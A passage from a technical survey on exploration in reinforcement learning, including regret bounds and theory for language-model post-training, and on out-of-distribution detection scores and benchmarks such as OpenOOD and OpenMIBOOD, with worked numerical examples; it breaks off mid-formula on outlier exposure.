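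Older algorithms use the same principle. R-max, published in 2002, assumes that any action the agent has tried fewer than m times leads to the highest possible reward. The successful robot behaves much like R-max with m = 1. MBIE-EB adds β/√N to the estimated reward of each action and then plans as if the sum were the true reward.

Optimism works because the agent earns a high reward if a place is as good as its optimistic estimate, and otherwise the visit improves the estimate and shrinks the bonus. If the agent takes one action in one state N times, the bonuses add up to c(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), which is at most 2c√N. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the sum over all pairs of states and actions is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and even then it is at most 2c√(SAT). The average bonus per step is therefore at most 2c√(SA/T), which falls toward zero as T grows.

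### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. Researchers first used it on problems like the slot machines. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyses it for agents that move between states. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, then repeats three steps.

1. Draw one environment at random from the distribution.
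2. Work out the best policy for that environment and follow it for one episode.
3. Update the distribution with what happened, using Bayes' rule.

If the robot's prior already includes the layout of the chain, the robot is uncertain only about which door is correct in each room. On each attempt, it draws a guess at the correct door for every room and follows these guesses until one is wrong, which shows that the other door in that room is correct. On average it guesses wrong in five of the ten rooms, so it needs six attempts on average and never more than eleven.

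An optimistic agent uses its confidence bounds to choose actions, so a loose bound makes it explore more than it needs to. With posterior sampling, the bounds appear only in the analysis, so they don't affect the agent's actions. But the method depends on a suitable prior, because no amount of data can correct a prior that gives the true layout zero probability.

### How much reward exploration must cost

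Theorists usually measure exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. If the robot first reaches the station on its sixth attempt and succeeds every time after that, its regret is 5. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step approaches zero. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such an agent as eventually learning the optimal policy.

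Chen and colleagues present nearly matching upper and lower bounds for finite environments. Let K be the number of episodes, with S, A and H as before and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. An optimistic algorithm called MVP, a refinement of UCB-VI that updates its plan less often, has with high probability a regret of at most

min{ √(SAH³K), HK },

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Conversely, for any algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least a constant times the same expression. HK is simply the most reward anyone could lose.

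Without its constant and logarithms, the bound √(SAH³K) is √(20,000K) for an environment with ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode. For the first 200 episodes this is larger than HK, the maximum possible total loss, so the bound is uninformative there. The average loss per episode is at most 1 (out of a possible 10) after 20,000 episodes and at most 0.1 after two million. The chain of rooms is much easier than this because its doors involve no chance.

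The lower bound comes from environments in which one action is only slightly better than the rest. The agent earns 1 per step until an accident ends its reward for that episode. Most actions cause an accident with probability 1/H, but the best one causes an accident with probability 1/H − ε/H². Averaged over which action is best, any algorithm chooses a wrong action at least a third of the time until it has made about AH³/(18ε²) tries.

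Chen and colleagues also compare exploration with a much easier situation, in which the learner has a simulator and can jump directly to any state. In the worst case, learners with and without the simulator need the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. In small finite environments, then, having to reach unfamiliar states adds little to the number of samples needed to study them.

Earlier proofs were weaker. The best known guarantee for UCB-VI becomes optimal only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is two million in the example above. Chen and colleagues say that nobody knows whether UCB-VI needs that many episodes or whether a tighter proof would lower the number.

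### What the guarantees assume

These bounds assume that mistakes can be undone. The agent returns to a normal starting state at the beginning of each episode, so a bad choice can make it lose at most H in reward. For agents that run continuously, *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) gives a near-optimal bound of √(SADT), again up to logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the expected travel time by the best route between the two states that are farthest apart. If the robot can fall down a staircase and never get out, D is infinite and the bound is useless. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) similarly assumes a communicating environment, in which every state is reachable from every other. Optimism is particularly dangerous when this assumption fails, because an agent that expects the best from every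 untried action will eventually try one it can't recover from, such as going down the stairs.

The environment must also stay the same. After 10,000 uses of a door, the bonus is one hundredth of what it was after the first, even if a builder has since moved the door, so the agent has little reason to recheck a door it had found useless. Chen and colleagues call their environments "nonstationary" because the rules can differ between steps of an episode, such as the first and the fifth, but each step's rules are the same in every episode.

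Regret also depends entirely on task reward. If no state gives any reward, every policy has zero regret, including one that stands still. Even when rewards exist, an agent with low regret can ignore any unfamiliar part of the environment that could not improve its reward. Chen and colleagues describe separate work on reward-free exploration, in which the agent collects data without knowing the reward and must then plan well for whatever reward someone specifies. This is closer to studying the unfamiliar for its own sake, but it still differs from methods based on learning progress or information gain, which reward the agent for what it learns.

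### When no observation repeats

The most restrictive assumption is that there is a finite list of states the agent can recognise and count. The bounds grow with the number of states, and a building with 100 light switches already has 2¹⁰⁰. For a robot with a camera, changing light and sensor noise also make every image different from all earlier ones. If the robot counts exact images, each new image has a count of zero, so a corridor it has crossed a thousand times gets the same bonus as one it has never entered. To recognise the familiar corridor, it needs some measure of how similar the new image is to the old ones.

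Exploration in large environments therefore needs a novelty score. Neural networks can compute one using pseudo-counts or random network distillation. This score can fail in the same ways as a detector's score. If an unfamiliar room gets the same score as a familiar one, the score will not direct the robot toward it.

Some theoretical work replaces visit counts with a score based on features. Suppose a fixed function φ describes each input by d numbers. Let Σ be the sum of φφᵀ over all past inputs, a d-by-d matrix that records which combinations of features the agent has seen. The bonus for a new input is proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). If each room has its own feature, equal to 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of Σ holds the visit counts and the formula gives exactly 1/√N.

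Other features let the agent generalise. Suppose it has seen 100 inputs with features (1, 0) and four with features (0, 1). The formula gives 0.1 for another input of the first kind and 0.5 for another of the second. An input with features (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never seen, gets √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4) ≈ 0.40. However, the formula treats two inputs with the same features as the same input, even if they differ in some important way.

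### Theory for language models

States also rarely repeat in language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward typically comes only at the end, for example if the answer is correct. This resembles the chain of rooms, except that each room has tens of thousands of doors, one for each possible next token.

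A language model doesn't start from random actions, though, since its earlier training makes sensible text more probable. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how much this helps in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They consider policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/κ),

where x is the prompt, y is the whole response, π_base is the model before reinforcement learning, and training adjusts the d numbers in θ. The constant κ sets a penalty for departing from the base model. Coverage, written C, is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. If the base model writes a correct proof once in a million responses and the best policy almost always writes it, C is about a million.

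The efficiency of learning then depends on how many responses someone must evaluate and how many the model must generate. A method that learns from its own responses without seeking novelty can need about C evaluations. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier method, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus. XPO needs only about d²/ε² evaluations to come within ε of the best policy, whatever the value of C, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

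Foster and colleagues prove that if κ is small and there are enough features, any algorithm in their framework must either evaluate at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of responses that grows in proportion to C, up to a limit set by κ. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, has two phases. In the first, it generates many pairs of responses from the base model but requests evaluations only when the features of a pair differ in a direction that its data barely cover. It measures this with √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ is now the difference between the two responses' features. In the second phase, it requests evaluations for one pair in every round, whatever the features. One response comes straight from the base model, and the algorithm picks the other from the base model's responses, favouring those with high reward under its current estimate. In total, SpannerSampling needs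 few evaluations and generates a number of responses proportional to C.

Exploring token by token can be much more efficient. With an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. In the chain of rooms, a base policy that picks doors at random has a coverage of 1,024 for the whole route but only 2 for each door. The proof requires that the learner can return to a partial response and continue from there, which is easy with text but often impossible for a robot.

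The theory also assumes that the features are fixed in advance and can express the best policy. Foster and colleagues compare this to training only the last layer of a network, so the theorems don't cover a model that develops new features as it learns. Each response starts fresh from a prompt, so no mistake has lasting consequences. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) likewise states its guarantee in terms of the base model's coverage. For a training method called KimiPO, the sufficient number of policy updates grows roughly with the fourth root of that coverage, and the trained model retains coverage of good responses.

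Foster and colleagues' definition of the best policy also excludes some very unfamiliar responses. The penalty for always giving a particular response is κ·log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under the base model. If κ is 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty for a response that the base model gives once in a million tries is about 0.7, which a reward of 1 still outweighs. If the probability is below about two in a billion, the penalty exceeds the largest possible reward. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the guarantee without ever finding such a response, even if it is the only correct one.

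## Benchmark tests of detectors on images

The theorems show that no score works against every unfamiliar distribution, but they don't show how well detectors work on the images people actually collect. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, each of which fixes a training dataset and several unfamiliar ones. Most of the detectors they test are post-hoc, meaning they compute a novelty score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces.

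### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If h is the list of the image's features, the logit of class k is z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where training sets the weights w_k and the constant b_k. The softmax probability of class k is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Three common scores need only the logits. All are written here so that a higher value means a less familiar input.

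- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − max p_k
- Maximum logit: −max z_k
- Energy: −log Σ exp(z_k)

The energy score is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, so the energy score is always close to the negative of the largest logit. Softmax probability can behave quite differently, as two invented inputs to a three-class classifier show.

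| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 2 | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| (12, 10, 10) | 0.787 | 12 | 12.24 | −12.24 |

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e¹⁰, so the probabilities stay the same. The energy falls by 10, so an energy detector treats the input with the higher logits as much more familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values (the negative of the energy) of 11.19 and 7.11.

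Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, because training lowers the energy of familiar pictures. Training doesn't guarantee this. The usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the two inputs in the table have the same loss for any given label. But training can lower energy indirectly, by lengthening feature vectors that point toward the right class. This reduces the loss by widening the differences between the logits, and it also lowers the energy. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that familiar pictures had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. They suggest that this is why energy and maximum logit tended to do best across their nine small test datasets.

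Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax probability with energy cut the average FPR95 on six unfamiliar datasets from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On photographs of textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% while AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

### Scores from the features

Logits lack much of the information in the features. A ResNet-18, a common small network, computes 512 features and, with ten classes, reduces them to ten logits. The features can therefore change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit, and an unfamiliar picture may differ from the training data mainly in those directions.

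The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average. It is

min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features scatter around their class averages. The formula has the same form as the feature-based bonus for exploration. It counts distance in standard deviations, so if one feature has a standard deviation of 4 and another of 1, a deviation of 4 counts as one unit in the first and four in the second. A single matrix Σ serves all classes, which assumes that every class scatters in the same way.

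The nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the score as the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. The detector must store those vectors and search them for every new image.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined both sources of information in a virtual-logit matching score, which treats "unfamiliar" as an extra class and calculates a logit for it.

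1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b_k vanish, then find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the training features.
2. For a new picture, compute r, the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr has the same average on training pictures as the largest logit.
4. Add αr to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score.

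The score is exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(z_k)). It ranks pictures in the same order as αr − log Σ exp(z_k), so it adds the information from r to the energy score. If the average largest logit is 10 and the average r is 0.5, then α is 20. For a picture with logits (12, 10, 10), the score is 0.10 if r is 0.5 and 0.85 if r is 0.7. A score based only on logits would be the same in both cases.

Wang, Li and colleagues report that ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 across four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best existing method on the same classifier. They also found that scores based on features alone did relatively badly on iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals, where separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs depends on small differences between classes.

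### How OpenOOD compares detectors

In the standard experiment, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, mix its held-out test images with images from another dataset, compute a score for each image, and report AUROC and FPR95. For a long time, each group chose its own datasets. Zhang and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and found little consistency in which datasets were paired. Some papers had also tuned their detectors on the same images they later used for testing.

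*OpenOOD v1.5*, their benchmark from 2023, applies the same procedure to about 40 methods.

| Training data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

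CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet also shows everyday objects. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from 980 ImageNet categories that are not in ImageNet-1K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked pictures. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K with 200 classes, so experiments on it need less compute.

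Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed things the classifier had trained on. They tuned each detector on unfamiliar pictures that don't appear in the final test. They trained each of the smaller classifiers three times, but for ImageNet-1K they mostly used single networks that others had already trained, so those results have no error estimate.

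The table gives the AUROC of eight post-hoc scores on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes most features and rescales the rest. Both then normally compute the energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
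| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was best on every benchmark. Of the eight methods, ASH was the best on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score led on the near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 but fell behind plain softmax probability on the one for ImageNet-1K. Methods that change how the classifier trains did best on the CIFAR datasets but gave no general advantage on ImageNet. Training with example outliers helped mainly when the outliers resembled the unfamiliar test images.

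ASH and ReAct performed much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 network with a vision transformer. Transformers classified ImageNet pictures more accurately, at about 81% compared with 76%, but were not clearly better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the test datasets. ViM, for example, still does well on OpenOOD's far-OOD group for ImageNet, which includes three of the four datasets from its original evaluation. On the near-OOD group, it does worse than softmax probability, the method it was meant to improve on.

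### How far near-OOD results lag

On ImageNet-1K, ASH ranked 4% of pairs of familiar and far-OOD pictures in the wrong order, and 22% of familiar and near-OOD pairs. The highest near-OOD result in the benchmark, an AUROC of 0.82, came from combining ASH with a classifier trained on distorted and blended versions of its training pictures. Zhang and colleagues also observed that improvements in far-OOD detection had usually come with smaller improvements in near-OOD detection.

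Part of this gap arises because the benchmark sorts the ImageNet datasets by difficulty. It groups the CIFAR datasets by content, and for those the gap is smaller or reversed. For models trained on CIFAR-100, softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.80 on near-OOD images and 0.78 on far-OOD images.

Detectors also performed worse when familiar classes looked different. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the familiar test set, a setup they call full-spectrum detection. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.1 for most methods. For softmax probability it fell from 0.76 to 0.61, because many of the added pictures received high novelty scores. This is a failure only for users who don't want the detector to flag covariate shift.

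### Comparisons since 2025

More recent work has tried to explain why the rankings change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on a convolutional network called VGG-13 and a vision transformer. They used four training datasets and three training methods for VGG-13, with five runs of each combination. They used a separate image model to measure how far each unfamiliar dataset was from the training data, then grouped the datasets into near, middle and far by that distance rather than sorting them into near and far by hand.

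They also replaced AUROC with two measures that track how many bad inputs a system lets through as it accepts inputs in order of confidence. They used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best, rather than naming one winner.

On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were most often the best scores for near datasets. Scores that compare an image's features with class averages, class boundaries or stored training examples did best for far datasets. The best scores varied more on the transformer, but they often measured the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data, as ViM does. Simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images on both networks.

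Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network without running it on any unfamiliar data. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the trained classifier, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster and how closely the class averages align with the weights w_k. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it selected about eight of the 22 scores. The performance gap between the best score on this shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

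That comparison favours the predictor, because it compares the best of eight scores with a single score. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the reduction. The predictor beat them on ResNet-18, but did only about as well on ImageNet classifiers and on transformers. A user would still have to pick one score from the shortlist. The measurements appear to contain useful information about closely related networks, but they aren't yet enough to choose a detector.

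### Repairing the Mahalanobis score

In 2023, the Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing on ImageNet-1K near-OOD images. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes much of this failure to the length of the feature vectors, which can be strongly correlated with the score. Unfamiliar images with short feature vectors then appear familiar. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing class averages and distances has since made the score competitive.

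Short feature vectors can make unfamiliar pictures score as familiar. Suppose pictures have 100 features, and those of one class scatter around an average vector of length 5, with variance 1 in each feature. A typical familiar picture then lies about √100 = 10 units from the average. An unfamiliar picture whose feature vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the average lies only √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 units away, so it looks more familiar than almost any picture from the class. After normalisation, the typical familiar picture is still about 10 units from the average, but the unfamiliar one is more than 12 units away. Density scores have the same problem with the all-zero image.

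Vector length helps the energy score, because short vectors tend to give small logits and high energy, but it can harm the Mahalanobis score.

*Mahalanobis++* reports that normalisation also makes the features better fit the bell curves that the method assumes, and that the new score beat nearest-neighbour and cosine-similarity scores in every case considered. In an independent check by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the normalised score beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but on their smaller datasets it was rarely in the leading group. In a further test on 47 ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the original was best in 6%.

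### Detectors that use the names of classes

Another group of detectors uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions. These models convert both pictures and text into vectors that can be compared directly. To build a detector, designers only need to write a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each familiar class. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a standard method of this kind, computes

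max over k of exp(cos(I, T_k)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(I, T_j)/τ),

where I is the picture's vector, T_k is the vector of the phrase for class k, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities differ. It flags the picture if this value is low. The formula is a maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits, so it has the same limitation as before. If a picture is less similar to every phrase by the same amount, the value doesn't change.

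In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) extended MCM by averaging its values over several layers of the network instead of using only the last one. They used unlabelled familiar pictures to choose the combination of layers whose scores were most concentrated. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and four unfamiliar datasets, this lowered average FPR95 from 46% to 29% on one version of CLIP and from 42% to 31% on another, which divides each picture into smaller patches. Average AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.93 on the first version and from 0.91 to 0.94 on the second. However, on one dataset of scenes, FPR95 for the second version rose from 37% to 46%, and newer vision-language models benefited less reliably than CLIP.

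In their 2023 tests, Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP clearly beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD pictures but not consistently on near-OOD ones. They cautioned that few existing scores were compatible with CLIP. They also tested DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabeled pictures. A simple classifier trained on its features beat the ordinary classifier on both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures.

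The training data for models like CLIP probably included pictures of many of the objects missing from the designers' list of classes. A good result therefore shows that the model can tell whether a picture matches one of the listed names, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise when an object was absent from its training data.

### Medical images

The ranking of methods changes again on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) has three benchmarks. One uses microscope images of tumour cells, another uses frames from videos of gallbladder operations, and the third uses brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. For the brain scans, the near-OOD sets include scans of patients with strokes or tumours, and the far-OOD sets contain scans of hearts and abdomens.

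The table gives the AUROC averaged over all methods of each type.

| Information the score uses | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Features and classifier output | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Classifier output | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Scores based on the classifier's output performed close to chance on all three benchmarks. On brain scans, the best method was a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of the network. *OpenMIBOOD* reports that this method had an AUROC of 0.98 for stroke patients and almost 1 for patients with tumours. The same method had an AUROC of 0.50 on ImageNet-1K near-OOD pictures in OpenOOD, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have rejected it.

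One likely reason is that the brain-scan classifier has only two classes, so it reduces an entire scan to two logits that describe little beyond how much the scan resembles Alzheimer's disease. The scans from other collections may also differ in features such as contrast or processing, which early layers of a network can pick up, and a detector can use these differences without recognising a stroke. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

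These benchmarks also have few familiar images. The brain-scan test has 181 familiar scans, so only about nine lie above the threshold that accepts 95%. A few unusual scans could change FPR95 considerably.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a bad threshold

A detector in use needs a threshold, but AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given threshold. In a hypothetical example, detector A scores 90% of unfamiliar pictures higher than every familiar picture and the other 10% lower than every familiar picture. Detector B scores all unfamiliar pictures higher than 90% of familiar pictures but lower than the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar pictures, A misses 10% of unfamiliar pictures and B misses all of them.

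FPR95 shows this difference, but some papers reverse its definition, which also reverses the ranking of the two detectors. Under the reversed definition, A must flag every familiar picture to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, while B flags only 10% of familiar pictures. Which detector is better depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out another problem with benchmarks, which usually evaluate each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets separately and may even use a different threshold for each pair. A deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. They tested two fixed thresholds on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before computing the maximum softmax probability.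 One threshold gave 5% false alarms, and the other, which balanced misses and false alarms on CIFAR-100, gave 20%.

| Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.99 | 4% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.98 | 11% | 2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.90 | 51% | 17% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the detector classified half of the house numbers as familiar at the stricter threshold. The looser threshold reduced the misses to 17% but also flagged one in five familiar pictures.

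Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve, which averages the rates of misses and false alarms over all thresholds between 0 and 1. It rewards detectors that leave a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores, so that a slightly wrong threshold does little harm. But it depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score would change the measure without changing the order of any two pictures, and a designer could get the same decisions as before by moving the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

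The choice of measure doesn't always change which method looks best. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated their comparison with FPR95, the previous winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 cases. Setting the threshold for a chosen detector is a larger difficulty. As with conformal p-values, familiar pictures are enough to limit false alarms, but the detector's miss rate can still vary widely depending on which unfamiliar pictures it receives. ODIN's ranged from 4% to 51%.

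## Experiments on why detectors fail

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot remove failures like those of ODIN, because the usual scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. And if the classifier never learned what distinguishes its own classes from everything else, no formula can recover that information from the features.

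### Features that do not separate dogs from cats

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned to separate cats from vehicles, and the features it used to do this presumably fit dogs as well.

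To find out how far this happens in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on the features of pictures labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. The oracle then sorts new pictures from the same datasets. Because it learns from unfamiliar examples, which a real detector doesn't have, its AUROC indicates how much useful information the features contain. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using three unfamiliar datasets: textures, iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the thousand ImageNet-1K classes.

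Li and colleagues used the oracle to split the Mahalanobis score's error into parts. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score, all features | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis score, most useful features only | 0.87 |
| Oracle | 0.92 |

Indistinguishable features account for the 0.08 gap between the oracle and a perfect score. Irrelevant features account for the 0.12 gap between the two Mahalanobis scores, and the remaining 0.05 has other causes. To find the most useful features, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC.

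Irrelevant features make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect because the Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations in every direction. Suppose there are 500 directions, and familiar features vary in each with variance 1. The total for familiar pictures then averages 500, with a standard deviation of √1000 ≈ 32. If unfamiliar pictures differ in only ten directions, and this raises their average total by 20, the difference is less than one standard deviation. If the score used only those ten directions, the standard deviation for familiar pictures would be √20 ≈ 4.5, and the same difference would be easy to detect.

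Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best features to keep differ from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so designers can't choose them from familiar data alone. ViM and relative Mahalanobis, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. On the transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score.

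Larger networks reduce the error from indistinguishable features, but slowly. With the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on pictures from across the internet, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. They call this error irreducible, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the features of one late layer. A more flexible classifier might do better, as might one that combined several layers, as the best detector on brain scans did.

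### Confident mistakes and ambiguous pictures

Scores based on logits have the same problems, because the network computes its logits from the same features. Li and colleagues tested four such scores on 14 networks and the same three unfamiliar datasets. Detectors using these scores accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures, with an average FPR95 of 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy (how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes).

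Networks label some unfamiliar pictures confidently. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K were so confident about photographs of striped textures that all the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing. Familiar pictures can also be ambiguous, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

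The result was similar for text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right 96% of the time. On sentence pairs about image captions, FPR95 was at least 95% for every score, no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, which many users would not want a detector to flag.

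Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one did not reliably improve detection. The sum of the Mahalanobis score and softmax probability improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### A Bayesian classifier that gets worse with more data

Many researchers have proposed epistemic uncertainty as a better novelty score. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability distribution over its parameters θ, instead of a single setting, and averages the predictions. Its total uncertainty about the label y then has two parts:

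H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

H is entropy, and E is the average over θ. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty of the individual parameter settings. I(y; θ), the mutual information between the label and the parameters, is the epistemic part, and it is large when the settings' predictions differ. If two equally plausible settings put the chance that a picture shows a cat at 99% and 1%, the average is 50%. Each setting has little uncertainty on its own, so about 92% of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

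Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about which known label to assign. As familiar data accumulate, the plausible settings of the model converge and this uncertainty approaches zero, even for pictures of things the classifier has never seen. They showed this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted airplanes, dogs and trucks using the features of an existing network. As the training data grew, detection of unfamiliar images got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

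The experiment covers only one type of Bayesian model. A linear layer has a fixed number of parameters, so more data shrinks its uncertainty everywhere at once. Some other models, such as Gaussian processes that compare inputs only with close neighbours, stay uncertain far from their data however much data they have. Li and colleagues also displayed the maximum softmax probability, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A score that used only the epistemic part could in principle still rank pictures correctly, because uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.2 keep their order when they fall to 0.004 and 0.002.

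### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure gives the network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. It minimises

E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

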